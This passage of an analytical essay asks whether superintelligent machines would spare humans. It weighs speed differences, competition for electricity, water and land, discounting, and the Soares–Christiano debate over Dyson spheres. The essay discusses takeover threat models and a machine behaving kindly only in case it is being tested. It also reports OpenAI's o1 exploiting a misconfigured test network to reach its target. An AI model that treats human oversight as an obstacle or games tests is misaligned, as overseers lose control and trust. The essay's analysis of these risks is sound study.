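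A large speed ratio could bring back part of the obstacle. At a ratio of 10,000, human speech would reach the machine at about one word an hour in machine time, and at 10 million each word would take more than six weeks. Conversation would be tedious but not hopeless. In the age of sail, the East India Company's directors in London sent instructions to India by letters that could take six months to arrive. A person can also write a long message in advance and send it all at once.

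A harder problem is that the machines' plans may change while people are making up their minds. If a parliament takes three months to ratify an agreement, machines that think 10,000 times faster than humans go through 2,500 subjective years, and they may no longer want what they asked for. A simple standing arrangement would last better. In Grace's example of one, the ants leave the house and find a plate of honey in the garden.

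The machine could avoid the tedium by sending a slow delegate. Hanson assumes that ems can be copied and that the copies can run at different speeds. Slower copies need less computing power, so a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human could run a human-speed copy with about one ten-thousandth of the computing power it uses itself, plus the memory to store the copy. Current chatbots avoid the wait more simply because the model does no computing for a user between messages.

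But a slow delegate would soon be out of date. When it reported back after one day of talks, its original would have spent 27 years thinking about other things. A chain of intermediaries might help, since each could keep up with its neighbours. Hanson expects ems' speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times as fast as the one below, so only four or five steps would separate a human from a mind 10,000 times faster. The human's answer would still take just as long to reach the fastest mind.

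A delegate works best if speed is the only difference between the machine and people. A mind that thinks human thoughts very fast can talk with people normally once it slows down. But if the machine also has concepts that people can't grasp, its slow copy will have them too. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans devoted to serving ants. In one of his stories, the humans can help only by passing on information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus.

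Conitzer asks how people could instruct a superintelligence that was willing to obey, but the same difficulty would affect negotiations. Grace answers this kind of worry by arguing that a useful deal requires only a few of the smarter party's concepts. For example, ants would benefit greatly from understanding "Go over there and we won't kill you." She is probably right about threats that people can understand, such as a machine wanting the land under a town. Her reply is less convincing for dangers like the fungus, where people might not know what to ask for.

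### Too slow to intervene

People might also be too slow to notice what the machines were doing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that because humans act so slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He compared this to driving a car into a wall before you can react to what you see.

Wiener's point is partly about information. A patient with locomotor ataxia can have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the body sends back no signals about its position. Similarly, people might have a working off switch but not learn that they should use it until too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine running 10,000 times faster than humans would experience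 six months in 26 minutes.

A real factory would still make bottles at its usual pace, but some activities run at the speed of computers. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The staff couldn't work out what was wrong quickly enough to prevent the loss, even though the software wasn't intelligent or designed to harm anyone.

Wiener's warning partly supports premise 4, because people who can't react in time make poor rivals. But they may also be unable to stop incidental destruction, even by a machine that would have changed course if they had objected in time. Wiener therefore thought that people who start a machine they can't interrupt had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

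He also thought the trouble arises whichever side is faster. His example was a scientist contributing to science, which progresses so slowly that 50 years of it are like a day in one person's life. The scientist sees only a small part of the process. A fast machine that relied on human institutions would have the same problem. If it asked people for a power station that took five years to build, it would wait 50,000 subjective years to find out whether it had asked for the right one.

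### What happened to other species

One essayist uses examples from biology to argue that even a powerful AI whose goals differ from ours would probably leave us alone or cooperate with us. The essayist sorts peaceful relations between unequal species into mutualism, avoidance and indifference. In mutualism, both species benefit. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves, in turn, seem to find rodents more easily among the monkeys. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people are indifferent to most plankton. The essayist concludes that catastrophes make up a small, perhaps negligible, share of all relations between species.

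This is a useful correction to the idea that the strong always destroy the weak, but the sample includes a huge number of species that people have never met or have no use for. Many, such as plankton, live where people don't want to build. Humans are large animals spread over most of the habitable land, so large land animals in places that people settled are a better guide to what would happen to us. Australia and the Americas lost most of theirs in the millennia around people's arrival, though scientists still disagree about how much of this was due to climate.

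Examples drawn from living species also leave out those that died out. Hunters killed Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, for food, and it was extinct 27 years after a naturalist first described it in 1741. Counting extinctions misses a lot of harm too. Farmers have ploughed up nearly all of North America's tallgrass prairie, but many of its species survive in the remnants. The essayist admits that human indifference has badly damaged rainforest species, but doesn't try to measure such losses.

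Bees are the essay's main example of mutualism, because people have a reason to protect the insects that pollinate their crops. But only half of the bumblebee species found in Oklahoma in 1949 were still there in 2013. Farmers need some bees for pollination, but they can meet much of that need with honeybee hives and let the wild species decline.

The essayist also argues that greater capability shouldn't change the mix of outcomes, since it makes cooperation, avoidance and killing all easier. But it need not make them easier by the same amount, and a species that was safe only because it was hard to catch can lose that protection. Blue whales were too fast for whalers in rowing boats until steam-powered ships and explosive harpoons came into use in the late nineteenth century. Within about a hundred years, whalers had killed more than 99 percent of the blue whales around Antarctica.

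## Which resources machines and humans both need

Whalers chased blue whales because they could sell the oil from their blubber. According to Premise 2 of the argument for peace, machines would have no such reason to trouble people, since the two need different things. This is plausible for food and air, but much less so for electricity, which households and data centres already draw from the same grids.

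### Two habitats

Švedić compares the materials, energy, temperature, pressure and land that suit people with those that suit machines. The table gives rough figures for each, for humans and for present-day electronics.

| | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Food, water, oxygen | Silicon, copper and other metals |
| Energy | About 100 watts each, as food | Electricity from any source |
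| Temperature | −50°C to 50°C, with clothes and shelter | −55°C to 125°C for rugged chips |
| Pressure | At least half that at sea level | None |
| Land | Fertile soil and fresh water | Any solid ground, or none |

By this comparison, the Earth is a poor place to put a machine. Its damp, oxygen-rich air corrodes metal, night and cloud interrupt the sunlight, and strong gravity means that lifting anything off the surface takes a lot of energy. Švedić argues that asteroids or Mercury would suit a machine better. Sunlight at Mercury is nearly seven times as strong as at the Earth, and an asteroid's gravity is so weak that a machine could lift metal off it with very little energy. Machines might then mostly leave the Earth alone, much as people mostly leave the interior of Antarctica alone because almost anywhere else is a better place to live.

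But machines also need somewhere to put their heat, and space is awkward for that. With no air or water to carry heat away, a machine has to radiate it. A surface at absolute temperature *T* can radiate at most

power per square metre = *σT*<sup>4</sup>,

where *σ* is a physical constant. At 27°C this comes to about 460 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre in space would need more than two square kilometres of radiator surface. (Running hotter would help, since radiators at 127°C need only a third of the area.) On Earth, the same data centre could get rid of its heat by evaporating about 36 million litres of water a day. The asteroid belt also gets only about a seventh as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth. These are engineering costs and a capable machine could pay them, but they make the Earth look better than the table suggests.

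Today's machines also do best in conditions that would suit an office, and even a chip that could survive on an asteroid can still be cheaper to run on Earth. In *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, Korecki and Carissimo (2026) describe the data centre as if it were an organism. They give its preferred range as 18 to 27°C and 40 to 60 percent humidity, and its preferred locations as cold, sunny places, where cooling and solar power are cheap. They think it competes with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with people and other animals for water and energy.

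### Using up and blocking

Ecologists distinguish two ways of competing. *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude* defines *exploitation competition* as one party consuming or controlling a resource and leaving less for others. In *interference competition*, the resource is still there, but a rival makes it harder to reach. Rabbits and sheep on the same hillside compete by exploitation even if they never meet, because the sheep can't eat grass that the rabbits have already eaten. A robin competes by interference when it chases other birds away from the seeds in a feeder.

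The kind of resource often determines the kind of competition. *Resource competition and technological diversity* suggests that rivals tend to fight directly over a resource that can't be divided, but can share a divisible one if they use it at different times or places. Fighting directly (interference) is closer to war, while using up what a rival needs (exploitation) is closer to incidental destruction, but either can be deadly for the loser.

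| Resource | Main form of competition | What a machine could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Using up | Its own power stations |
| A place to shed heat | Using up | Bigger radiators or colder places |
| Water | Using up | Dry cooling, which takes more power |
| Land | Blocking | Deserts, the sea or space |
| Metals | Using up | Scrap, poorer ores or asteroids |
| Chip factories | Both | Nothing, until it can build its own |

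### Competition for electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. The agency's November outlook put the 2030 figure at 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but the total keeps growing because people have taken up so many new and more energy-intensive uses of AI.

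Data centres cluster, so they can strain a local grid even when their share of the world's electricity is as small as three percent. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), which summarises a United Nations University report, says that data centres used 21 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all the country's urban households combined. The Irish grid operator has paused approvals for new data centres around Dublin until 2028.

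The competition also affects household bills. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions that set how much power plants are paid to be available when demand peaks. Sherman (2026) reports in *Data centers and your electric bills* that the price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres.

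Sherman, who writes for an Illinois consumer group, says that customers of the state's two big utilities pay 29 to 50 percent more for their electricity supply than two years ago, largely because of such auctions. The auctions probably explain less of the increase than Sherman suggests. Capacity makes up about a fifth of the supply price. Its cost rose eleven- to fourteenfold in the two auctions that serve Illinois, but that would raise the supply price by only 22 or 23 percent, most of the smaller increase but less than half of the larger one. PJM itself estimates that higher capacity costs could add 1.5 to 5 percent to some household bills, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*.

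The price of the energy itself has risen less. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) simulated American power markets hour by hour and estimated that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally and 15 percent in northern Virginia, and that the national figure will reach 12.3 percent by 2028. Energy makes up about half of a typical retail price, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *One monthly bill Americans can’t avoid is quietly surging*, so a 6.9 percent wholesale increase adds 3 or 4 percent to a bill. Roughly half of the extra payments to generators were a windfall for plants that already cost less to run than the market price.

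Unlike rabbits competing for grass, people can increase the supply of electricity by building more power stations. The IEA points out that in a region with spare supply, a steady new customer can even lower prices by spreading the fixed costs of the grid. At the moment, grid connections are often the scarcest resource. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms as well as data centres, are waiting to join the world's grids, according to WAM's *IEA* (2026). Data centres can also mildly block other users, because they often reserve more capacity than they need at first and nobody else can count on the unused part.

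At present, people do most of the blocking when humans and machines compete for resources. The Los Angeles Times' *AI's water strain includes surging demand from electricity use* (2026) reports that local opposition and restrictions stopped or delayed at least 45 American data-centre projects, worth nearly $68 billion, between April and June 2026. A machine that wanted to grow would see this opposition as an obstacle.

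### Water, heat, land and factories

Data centres mostly use water to carry heat away. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) estimates their direct consumption in the United States at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year and projects 60 to 110 billion by 2030. Generating their electricity consumed far more, about 211 billion gallons in 2023 by one estimate. Two-thirds of the data centres started since 2022 are in places already short of water.

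The local effects are less dramatic than those totals suggest. A former head of Phoenix's water department says in KJZZ's *Arizona data centers drive up water demand* (2026) that data centres often use about as much water as golf courses or drinks bottlers, and that cities won't connect one if they think it will make taps run dry. Hot, dry spells are more difficult. Data centres around Washington, D.C., used about 4 million gallons a day on average in 2025 but around 15 million on the peak day, according to Tom's Guide's *1 in 4 data centers sits in a water-stressed area*.

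Unlike people, who must drink water, machines could manage without it by using more electricity for cooling. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent, compared with dry cooling, at one company's new sites in Louisiana. Dry cooling there therefore takes between a third and a half more electricity. It may not save water overall, because power stations use water too. Around Phoenix, the Los Angeles Times reports, air-cooled systems can consume over 2.5 times as much water at the power station as water-cooled ones do. But a machine with solar panels and dry cooling needs hardly any water, and the most it could gain by taking a town's supply is the electricity the water would save.

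Heat is also becoming hard to handle. The IEA says a rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, has to shed as much heat as 30 household gas boilers produce. That heat has to go into air or rivers that people use, though for now the effect is local.

Data centres take up little land, but their power supply takes more. The United Nations University estimates that the land footprint of their electricity will be about 14,500 square kilometres in 2030, or about 0.01% of the world's land. Building a server hall on a field doesn't use up the land, but it prevents anyone from growing maize there.

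Metals are easier to share, because a machine could recycle the copper in a cable. Chip factories are harder to share. The IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, and memory makers can use much of the same equipment to make memory for phones and laptops. An owner can divide a factory's output between customers. But if a machine and its human owners both want to decide what the factory makes, they can't both get their way, and neither could replace the factory quickly.

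These figures show that machines and people now draw on the same supplies. They don't show that machines are competing with people on their own behalf. When a family in Illinois pays more for power, it is losing out to companies and to the people who use their chatbots, many of whom are also paying higher bills. The overlap also may not last, since it comes partly from choices people have made, such as building near existing cities and cables.

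### Three stages

A machine's needs would change as it came to depend less on people. One that still relies on human industry needs nearly everything humans need, though some of it only indirectly. For example, it needs breathable air and wheat because the technicians who maintain its power supply need them. The claim that machines and humans share no resources is therefore false at this stage. The shared needs also give the machine a reason to keep people alive. Every machine today is in this position. Korecki and Carissimo note that data centres can't yet reproduce without human help, and wonder whether that makes them parasites or partners.

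A machine expanding on Earth with its own mines, factories and power stations would no longer need the technicians or their air. It would still need land, energy and somewhere to put its heat, so most of the overlap with human needs would remain even though the machine depended on people much less. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argues that malice isn't the main danger from such machines, because people need scarce resources to survive and AIs may have other uses for those resources. It gives the example that AIs could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.

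How soon this would hurt people depends on how fast the machine grows. If each terawatt-hour of its electricity took up as much land as the United Nations University expects for 2030, a thousandfold increase over the 2030 level, or about ten doublings, would cover 14.5 million square kilometres, nearly the area of all the world's cropland. Ten doublings would take about 50 years at the pace the IEA projects for this decade, but could take less than a year at the pace Hanson expects of an em economy, which doubles every few weeks. The machine could put its panels in deserts first, but the world's hot deserts would not have room for many more doublings.

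Waste heat also limits how much power machines could use on Earth. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space, while people use around 20 terawatts from all sources. If machines released 1,200 terawatts from nuclear fuel or from power beamed down from orbit, the Earth would warm by roughly 2°C before it radiated away the extra one percent. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. A faster machine would reach this limit sooner, since faster thinking uses more power.

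Yudkowsky and colleagues assume that the machine keeps finding uses for more energy. A machine with a finite job, such as proving a list of theorems, might stop seeking more energy long before it needed farmland. But a machine that had to keep up with growing rivals could not safely stop, even if its own goals were modest.

The claim that machines and humans share no resources is closest to true for a machine that has its own mines, factories and power in space. Only a tiny share of the sun's light reaches the Earth, and a machine that ran on the rest would need nothing that people use. But it might still want the Earth, or build so much around the sun that it shaded the planet.

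Švedić's comparison of habitats therefore describes well where machines might end up, but not how they would get there. Korecki and Carissimo think data centres may move into orbit soon, yet an orbiting data centre that gets its chips from Taiwan still depends on human industry. To become independent, a machine needs a whole industrial base in space. One short cut would be a seed factory that builds copies of itself. In 1980, participants in a NASA study sketched one for the Moon that would weigh 100 tonnes and copy itself in about a year. If people agreed to build and launch a factory like that, machines might never need to expand much on Earth. Otherwise they would probably have to build a lot here first, among people who need the same land and power.

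### Whether a fast machine would wait

Even with a seed factory ready to launch, the machine would have to wait for it to arrive. A trip to the asteroid belt might take two years, which is 20,000 subjective years at a speed ratio of 10,000. Whether that matters depends on how the machine *discounts* the future, meaning how much less it values a benefit for arriving later. If it discounts at a rate *r* per subjective year, thinks *s* times faster than a human and has to wait *t* calendar years, the fraction of the value that remains is

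*D* = (1 + *r*)<sup>−*s* × *t*</sup>.

A machine that discounts by the calendar uses the same formula with *s* set to 1. The table compares the two at a rate of 1 percent.

| Wait | Subjective time | *D*, by subjective time | *D*, by calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days, to reach the Moon | 82 years | 0.44 | 0.9999 |
| One year, to build a solar farm | 10,000 years | 10<sup>−43</sup> | 0.99 |
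| Two years, to reach the asteroid belt | 20,000 years | 10<sup>−86</sup> | 0.98 |

Write *R* for what a resource on Earth would be worth to the machine if it had it now, and suppose that the belt offers an equally good one two years later. The gain from taking the one on Earth, which is the *V* in Švedić's condition for a fight, is then

*V* = *R* × (1 − *D*).

If a machine discounts by calendar time, *V* is only 2 percent of *R*, so even fairly weak human resistance could make a fight not worthwhile. But if it discounts by subjective time, *V* is practically all of *R*, and the asteroids have almost no value to it. Such a machine would also have little use for an empty desert, since a solar farm there would take 10,000 subjective years to build. It would want the existing power stations and chips, which people are already using.

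Thinking fast doesn't force a machine to be impatient in this way. If the machine discounts future gains because people might switch it off, and it puts the chance of that at 5 percent per calendar year, a two-year wait lowers the expected value of a gain by about 10 percent, however fast the machine thinks. A machine with equally fast rivals on Earth has more reason to discount by subjective years, since those rivals could use the wait to think.

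A machine that doesn't discount the future at all can wait as long as it likes, so *V* falls to zero if the asteroid belt is a perfect substitute for the Earth. But the machine could also use the Earth while the expedition was on its way. The asteroids replace the Earth's resources only if the machine has a limited use for resources, because a machine that can always use more will want both.

### A shared need for a cool Earth

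Lovelock expected peace for nearly the opposite reason to Švedić's. In the Gaia theory, living things help keep the planet's temperature steady, partly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Lovelock expected cyborgs to rely at first on this cooling, which comes from the whole organic world and not just from people. He thought it would also protect them from future catastrophes. War would then damage something both sides rely on.

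This is a useful correction to premise 2, because sharing a need doesn't always make two parties rivals. Two villages behind the same dike both need it, but protecting one doesn't leave the other less safe, and both have a reason to help with repairs. A cool planet is like the dike until the machines give off enough heat to warm it themselves. The Earth's capacity to shed heat then becomes something they can use up.

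Machines probably don't need the Earth to be as cool as we do, either. A review of *Novacene* in UnHerd points out that machines as powerful as Lovelock's might not need to keep the planet in any recognisable form. They could remove the warm atmosphere, for instance, or turn the whole Earth into processors. A less drastic change, to air at 50°C, would make cooling chips more expensive but wouldn't destroy them, while a few weeks at that temperature would kill a great many people and most of their crops.

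Machines might well prefer a colder Earth, because their chips would be easier to cool. At the height of the last ice age, the planet was only about 6°C cooler than it was before industry, and ice covered most of Canada. A data centre would run well in that climate. Without greenhouse gases, the Earth would average about −18°C, which would make cooling easier still but would make farming impossible. So machines and people might agree that the planet shouldn't get much hotter and still disagree badly about how cold it should be.

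If machines need only cooling, they can get it without living things. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the sulphur it threw into the stratosphere cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Machines could release sulphur there deliberately, or put a shade between the Earth and the sun. They would have plenty of time to build the shade, because the sun brightens by only about one percent every hundred million years, and the shade would have to block only that much sunlight by the end of that period. Lovelock's argument is stronger for sudden catastrophes, which might come while the machines still lacked a substitute for living things.

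Suppose, though, that Lovelock is right and the machines do need living things for cooling. They would need forests, soils and plankton, which helped cool the planet for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. Humans have lately been cutting down the forests and adding carbon dioxide to the air. A machine that relied on Gaia for cooling would have a good reason to protect the Amazon, and might try to stop humans from clearing it.

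## What it would cost a machine to leave humans alive

Even a machine that wanted the Earth's land, metal and sunlight might leave humans enough to survive, because they need such a small share. This is the idea behind premise 3 of the argument for peace. By most estimates the share is tiny, but the machine would still need some reason to give it up.

### When a machine would pay

The *cost of sparing* is the share of what a machine could achieve that it gives up by leaving humans alive. It is the same quantity as *V* in Švedić's condition for a fight, as long as we measure *V* as a share of everything the machine could ever achieve. Write *h* for the value the machine places on human survival, as a share of everything it wants. If humans can't do the machine any damage, it spares them when

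*h* > *V*.

Suppose that sparing people reduces what the machine could achieve by a millionth. A machine that gives their survival a weight of one hundred-thousandth will spare them, and one that gives it a weight of one ten-millionth won't. If the weight *h* is exactly zero, the machine wouldn't give up anything, even one solar panel, to save eight billion people.

A machine might want people alive because it feels affection for them, because they are useful to it, or because it expects someone else to reward it for sparing them.

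### The Earth's share of the sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wrote an essay in 2024 against the idea that machines would ignore the Earth because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines machines enclosing the Sun in a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth in daylight, they would have to leave a hole. A planet of radius *r* at a distance *d* from the Sun intercepts

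share of sunlight = *r*² / (4*d*²).

The Earth's radius *r* is about 6,370 kilometres and its distance from the Sun *d* is about 150 million kilometres, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky likens this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford to send it, but being rich doesn't make him want to.

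Readers on the forum LessWrong, which carries the same essay under the title *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, didn't like the example. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. That share of his fortune is over a million times the share of the Sun's light that the Earth would need. Another replied that he gave it to causes he had chosen, and that humans would be one of countless things a machine could use sunlight for.

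A third reader suggested a more sympathetic case, in which you start a company that makes $77 a year, Arnault takes it over and builds it up to $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you $77 a year as a pension. Most people would expect him to agree. The size of the Sun doesn't affect whether a machine would see its makers as founders with a claim on it or as one more group asking for a share.

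A hole in the shell to let sunlight through might not be enough to save us. A shell inside the Earth's orbit has to radiate away all the energy it collects, mostly as infrared. One LessWrong reader noticed that the Earth would then receive about as much heat from the shell as it gets from the Sun through the hole. Doubling the heat would warm the planet by roughly 50°C, so the machines would also have to steer their waste heat away from us.

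### What eight billion people use

People don't need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need

8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 100 watts = 800 gigawatts,

the output of about 800 large power stations. The sunlight that reaches the Earth comes to about 173,000 terawatts before clouds and ice reflect some of it. Our bodies therefore use about one part in 200,000 of it.

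Growing food wastes most of the light, however. An average hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes of grain a year, which works out at 0.15 watts of food energy per square metre. The same square metre receives about 180 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. Only one part in 1,200 ends up as food, so feeding everyone on wheat would take nearly 1,000 terawatts of sunlight. That is a little over half a percent of what reaches the Earth, and the fields would cover about five million square kilometres. (People now farm about three times as much cropland, partly because they waste food and feed crops to animals.)

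The Earth would freeze if it got only half a percent of its current sunlight, so people would have to live and farm in heated shelters. Keeping people alive takes much less light than keeping the Earth as it is, and the difference is even larger for matter.

| What the machine leaves | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output |
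| Sunlight to grow everyone's food | 2.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> of the Sun's output |
| 800 gigawatts, with no losses | 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> of the Sun's output |
| The whole Earth | Half the mass of the rocky planets |
| Space habitats for everyone | 10<sup>−9</sup> of the Earth's mass |

The fourth row is a problem for premise 3. The Earth makes up half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the giant planets are mostly hydrogen and helium. A machine that wants to take planets apart for rock and metal, and can't yet leave the solar system, would give up a great deal of material by sparing the Earth.

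Moving people into space habitats would take less material than leaving them the Earth. Participants in a 1975 NASA study designed a habitat for 10,000 people that would weigh about ten million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per person. At that rate, habitats for everyone alive would weigh about a billionth as much as the Earth. But one of the LessWrong readers warned that air and food would become expensive manufactured goods in an economy that was dismantling the planet. A machine that valued each human life at a dollar might therefore be unwilling to pay for the habitats.

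### Soares and Christiano on the price

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) describes what a completely indifferent machine would do. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote it partly in response to Grace's essay about trading with ants. He points out that living things contain a lot of energy. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area, which is about right for land. A machine could use that energy to expand sooner and reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

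The Sun has far more energy than we do, but a machine that can always use more would take both. Soares points out that enclosing the Sun would kill us even if the machine had no use for our bodies. (He adds that people left to themselves might build a rival superintelligence.)

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that Soares should put numbers on this. Christiano guessed that a machine would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humans. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible, and he is surely right, because the Sun gives off that much in about 50 millionths of a second.

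Christiano thinks the main drawback for a machine of sparing us is delay. A machine that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people by accident. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the machine down by closer to a month than a year, and that people who expect machines to advance very suddenly should expect a delay of hours or days.

A rough calculation shows how a month can cost so little. Because the universe is expanding, nothing that leaves today can ever reach a galaxy more than about 16 billion light years away. Each year of delay shrinks that limit by about one light year. The volume within a distance *R* is proportional to *R*³, so waiting *t* years loses

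share lost = 3*t* / *R*.

A patient machine that wants to fill the universe would lose 16 parts in a trillion of what it values by waiting a month, which is within Christiano's range. A machine that discounts the future by 1 percent per calendar year would lose nearly a thousandth, about fifty million times as much.

### Whether a machine would care slightly

Christiano argues that if a patient machine would give up so little by sparing people, even a faint preference for or against our survival would matter more than anything it could gain by killing us. He compares this with human spending. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and we spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and even on respecting gods that we are fairly sure don't exist.

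Christiano thinks slight concern for humans is plausible because a machine could end up with it in many ways. People would have made the machine, dealt with it and been important in its world. Its preferences would probably be messy and not entirely consistent, which leaves room for some concern for us. He could accept a chance of slight concern as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent.

A machine might also spare people because it isn't sure whether it is being tested in a simulation. Humans, or someone who sympathises with them, might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have already won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. If a machine stands to lose everything by failing such a test, a chance *p* of being in one adds *p* to *h*. One LessWrong reader thought that a superintelligence would put this chance well above 4.5 parts in ten billion, which would be enough reason to leave us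 our sunlight.

This argument resembles Pascal's wager and has the same weakness. A different tester might want something else, such as a frozen copy of humanity in good condition, and might reward the machine more for it. The machine would have to weigh all the possible testers against each other, and nobody knows what the result would be.

Soares replied that his essay was about machines that don't care about people at all, and that the argument for expecting human extinction needs a separate step to show that machines won't care. He thinks that step is sound. In his view, getting a machine to care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting it to share our values completely, and nobody is on track to do either.

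He did grant that a machine might well care a little about something similar to humans. But the machine might then replace us with something it liked better, and he doesn't count that as survival. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. Dogs are a more familiar case, since people are very fond of them and have still bred pugs that struggle to breathe.

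The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, takes the same position. In it, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* answers, "Not in the way that matters." It argues that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't 95 percent nice, because its reasons for acting nicely now may not lead it to give us anything later.

Both sides accept that a machine with no concern for people would kill them, and both think a machine could have some concern. They disagree about how likely that is, and about whether the concern would be for the people who actually exist.

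Christiano has the stronger argument about likelihood. Nobody understands machine values well enough to be confident that *h* is below a billionth. Humans are the only species we know of that could build a superintelligence, and they care about weaker creatures far more than that. This is only one example, but it is some evidence.

However, a machine might have other faint preferences that also take few resources to satisfy. If it will act on a billionth of its concern, it might also act on a faint wish to turn the Earth into a monument, or to cover it with something it finds more interesting than people. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a later essay on how many people would die, listed several such wishes, including making the Earth beautiful and saving its ecosystem without us. A few of these might leave people alive somewhere else, but not necessarily in a state they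 would choose.

### A share or a fixed amount

The same reader also argued that a machine that slightly prefers a universe with people in it might still use every galaxy for something it prefers more. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples.

Whether a machine would leave humans alive depends partly on what kind of concern it has for them. Suppose it could reach four billion galaxies, and sparing the Earth would mean giving up a billionth of them, or four galaxies. If it is willing to give up a fixed share of its resources for humans, and that share is more than a billionth, it will spare them. But if it values humans at one solar system's worth of resources, and would put every extra galaxy to equally good use, it won't, because the four galaxies are worth hundreds of billions of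 times more to it.

In reply, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that slight concern means the first kind, which people often show. Even people who mostly want to do the greatest good would probably not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. Critics answer that this is a quirk of human minds and a poor guide to AIs trained by trial and error. The disagreement is hard to settle because no mind has ever been in a position to give up a galaxy.

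The rule *h* > *V* therefore assumes that *h* stays the same share as the machine gains resources. Otherwise *h* shrinks as the machine's opportunities grow, and a larger universe gives the machine less reason to spare us.

### Machines that want a limited amount

The argument so far assumes that the machine can always use more energy. Yudkowsky admits that his argument depends on this, since machines that needed only a few gigawatts each would have no reason to enclose the Sun. He thinks commercial pressure will produce at least some machines that seek more. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

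Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, so they train them on harder and harder ones. Yudkowsky thinks this also trains the AIs to be relentless. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a computer and read some secret text, but a bug in the test kept that computer from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a second mistake in the test's setup, and used it to start the computer with a command to print the text.

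A machine can pursue a task relentlessly without seeking unlimited resources. Once o1 had the text, its task was complete. A LessWrong reader described a program for the board game Hex that was trained only to maximise its chance of winning. When it is sure to win, it takes more moves than it needs, because its training rewarded a quick win no more than a slow one. Its makers tried penalising long games, but the program either carried on as before or played worse.

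*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the same supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues more generally that an AI with many wants would want everything if even one of them had no limit. You want only so much oxygen, but you would probably always accept more wealth or a better world, so your wants as a whole have no limit. Even the goal of painting one car red could lead an AI to use more and more resources to make sure the car was red and to defend it from anyone who might paint it blue.

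A want that can never be completely satisfied can still become very weak. Suppose that a machine with *x* watts of power is satisfied to the degree

*u* = *x* / (*x* + *m*),

where *m* is one gigawatt. It is half satisfied with one gigawatt and 91 percent satisfied with ten. If it had the Sun's entire output, leaving a hole for the Earth would cost it about 10<sup>−27</sup> of its satisfaction, so even an absurdly faint concern for people would be enough to save us. But if its concern were exactly zero, it would still close the hole.

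Messy preferences also support both sides of the argument. The more separate wants a machine has, the more likely it is that one of them has no limit, as the book's supplement says, and that one of them concerns people, as Christiano argued.

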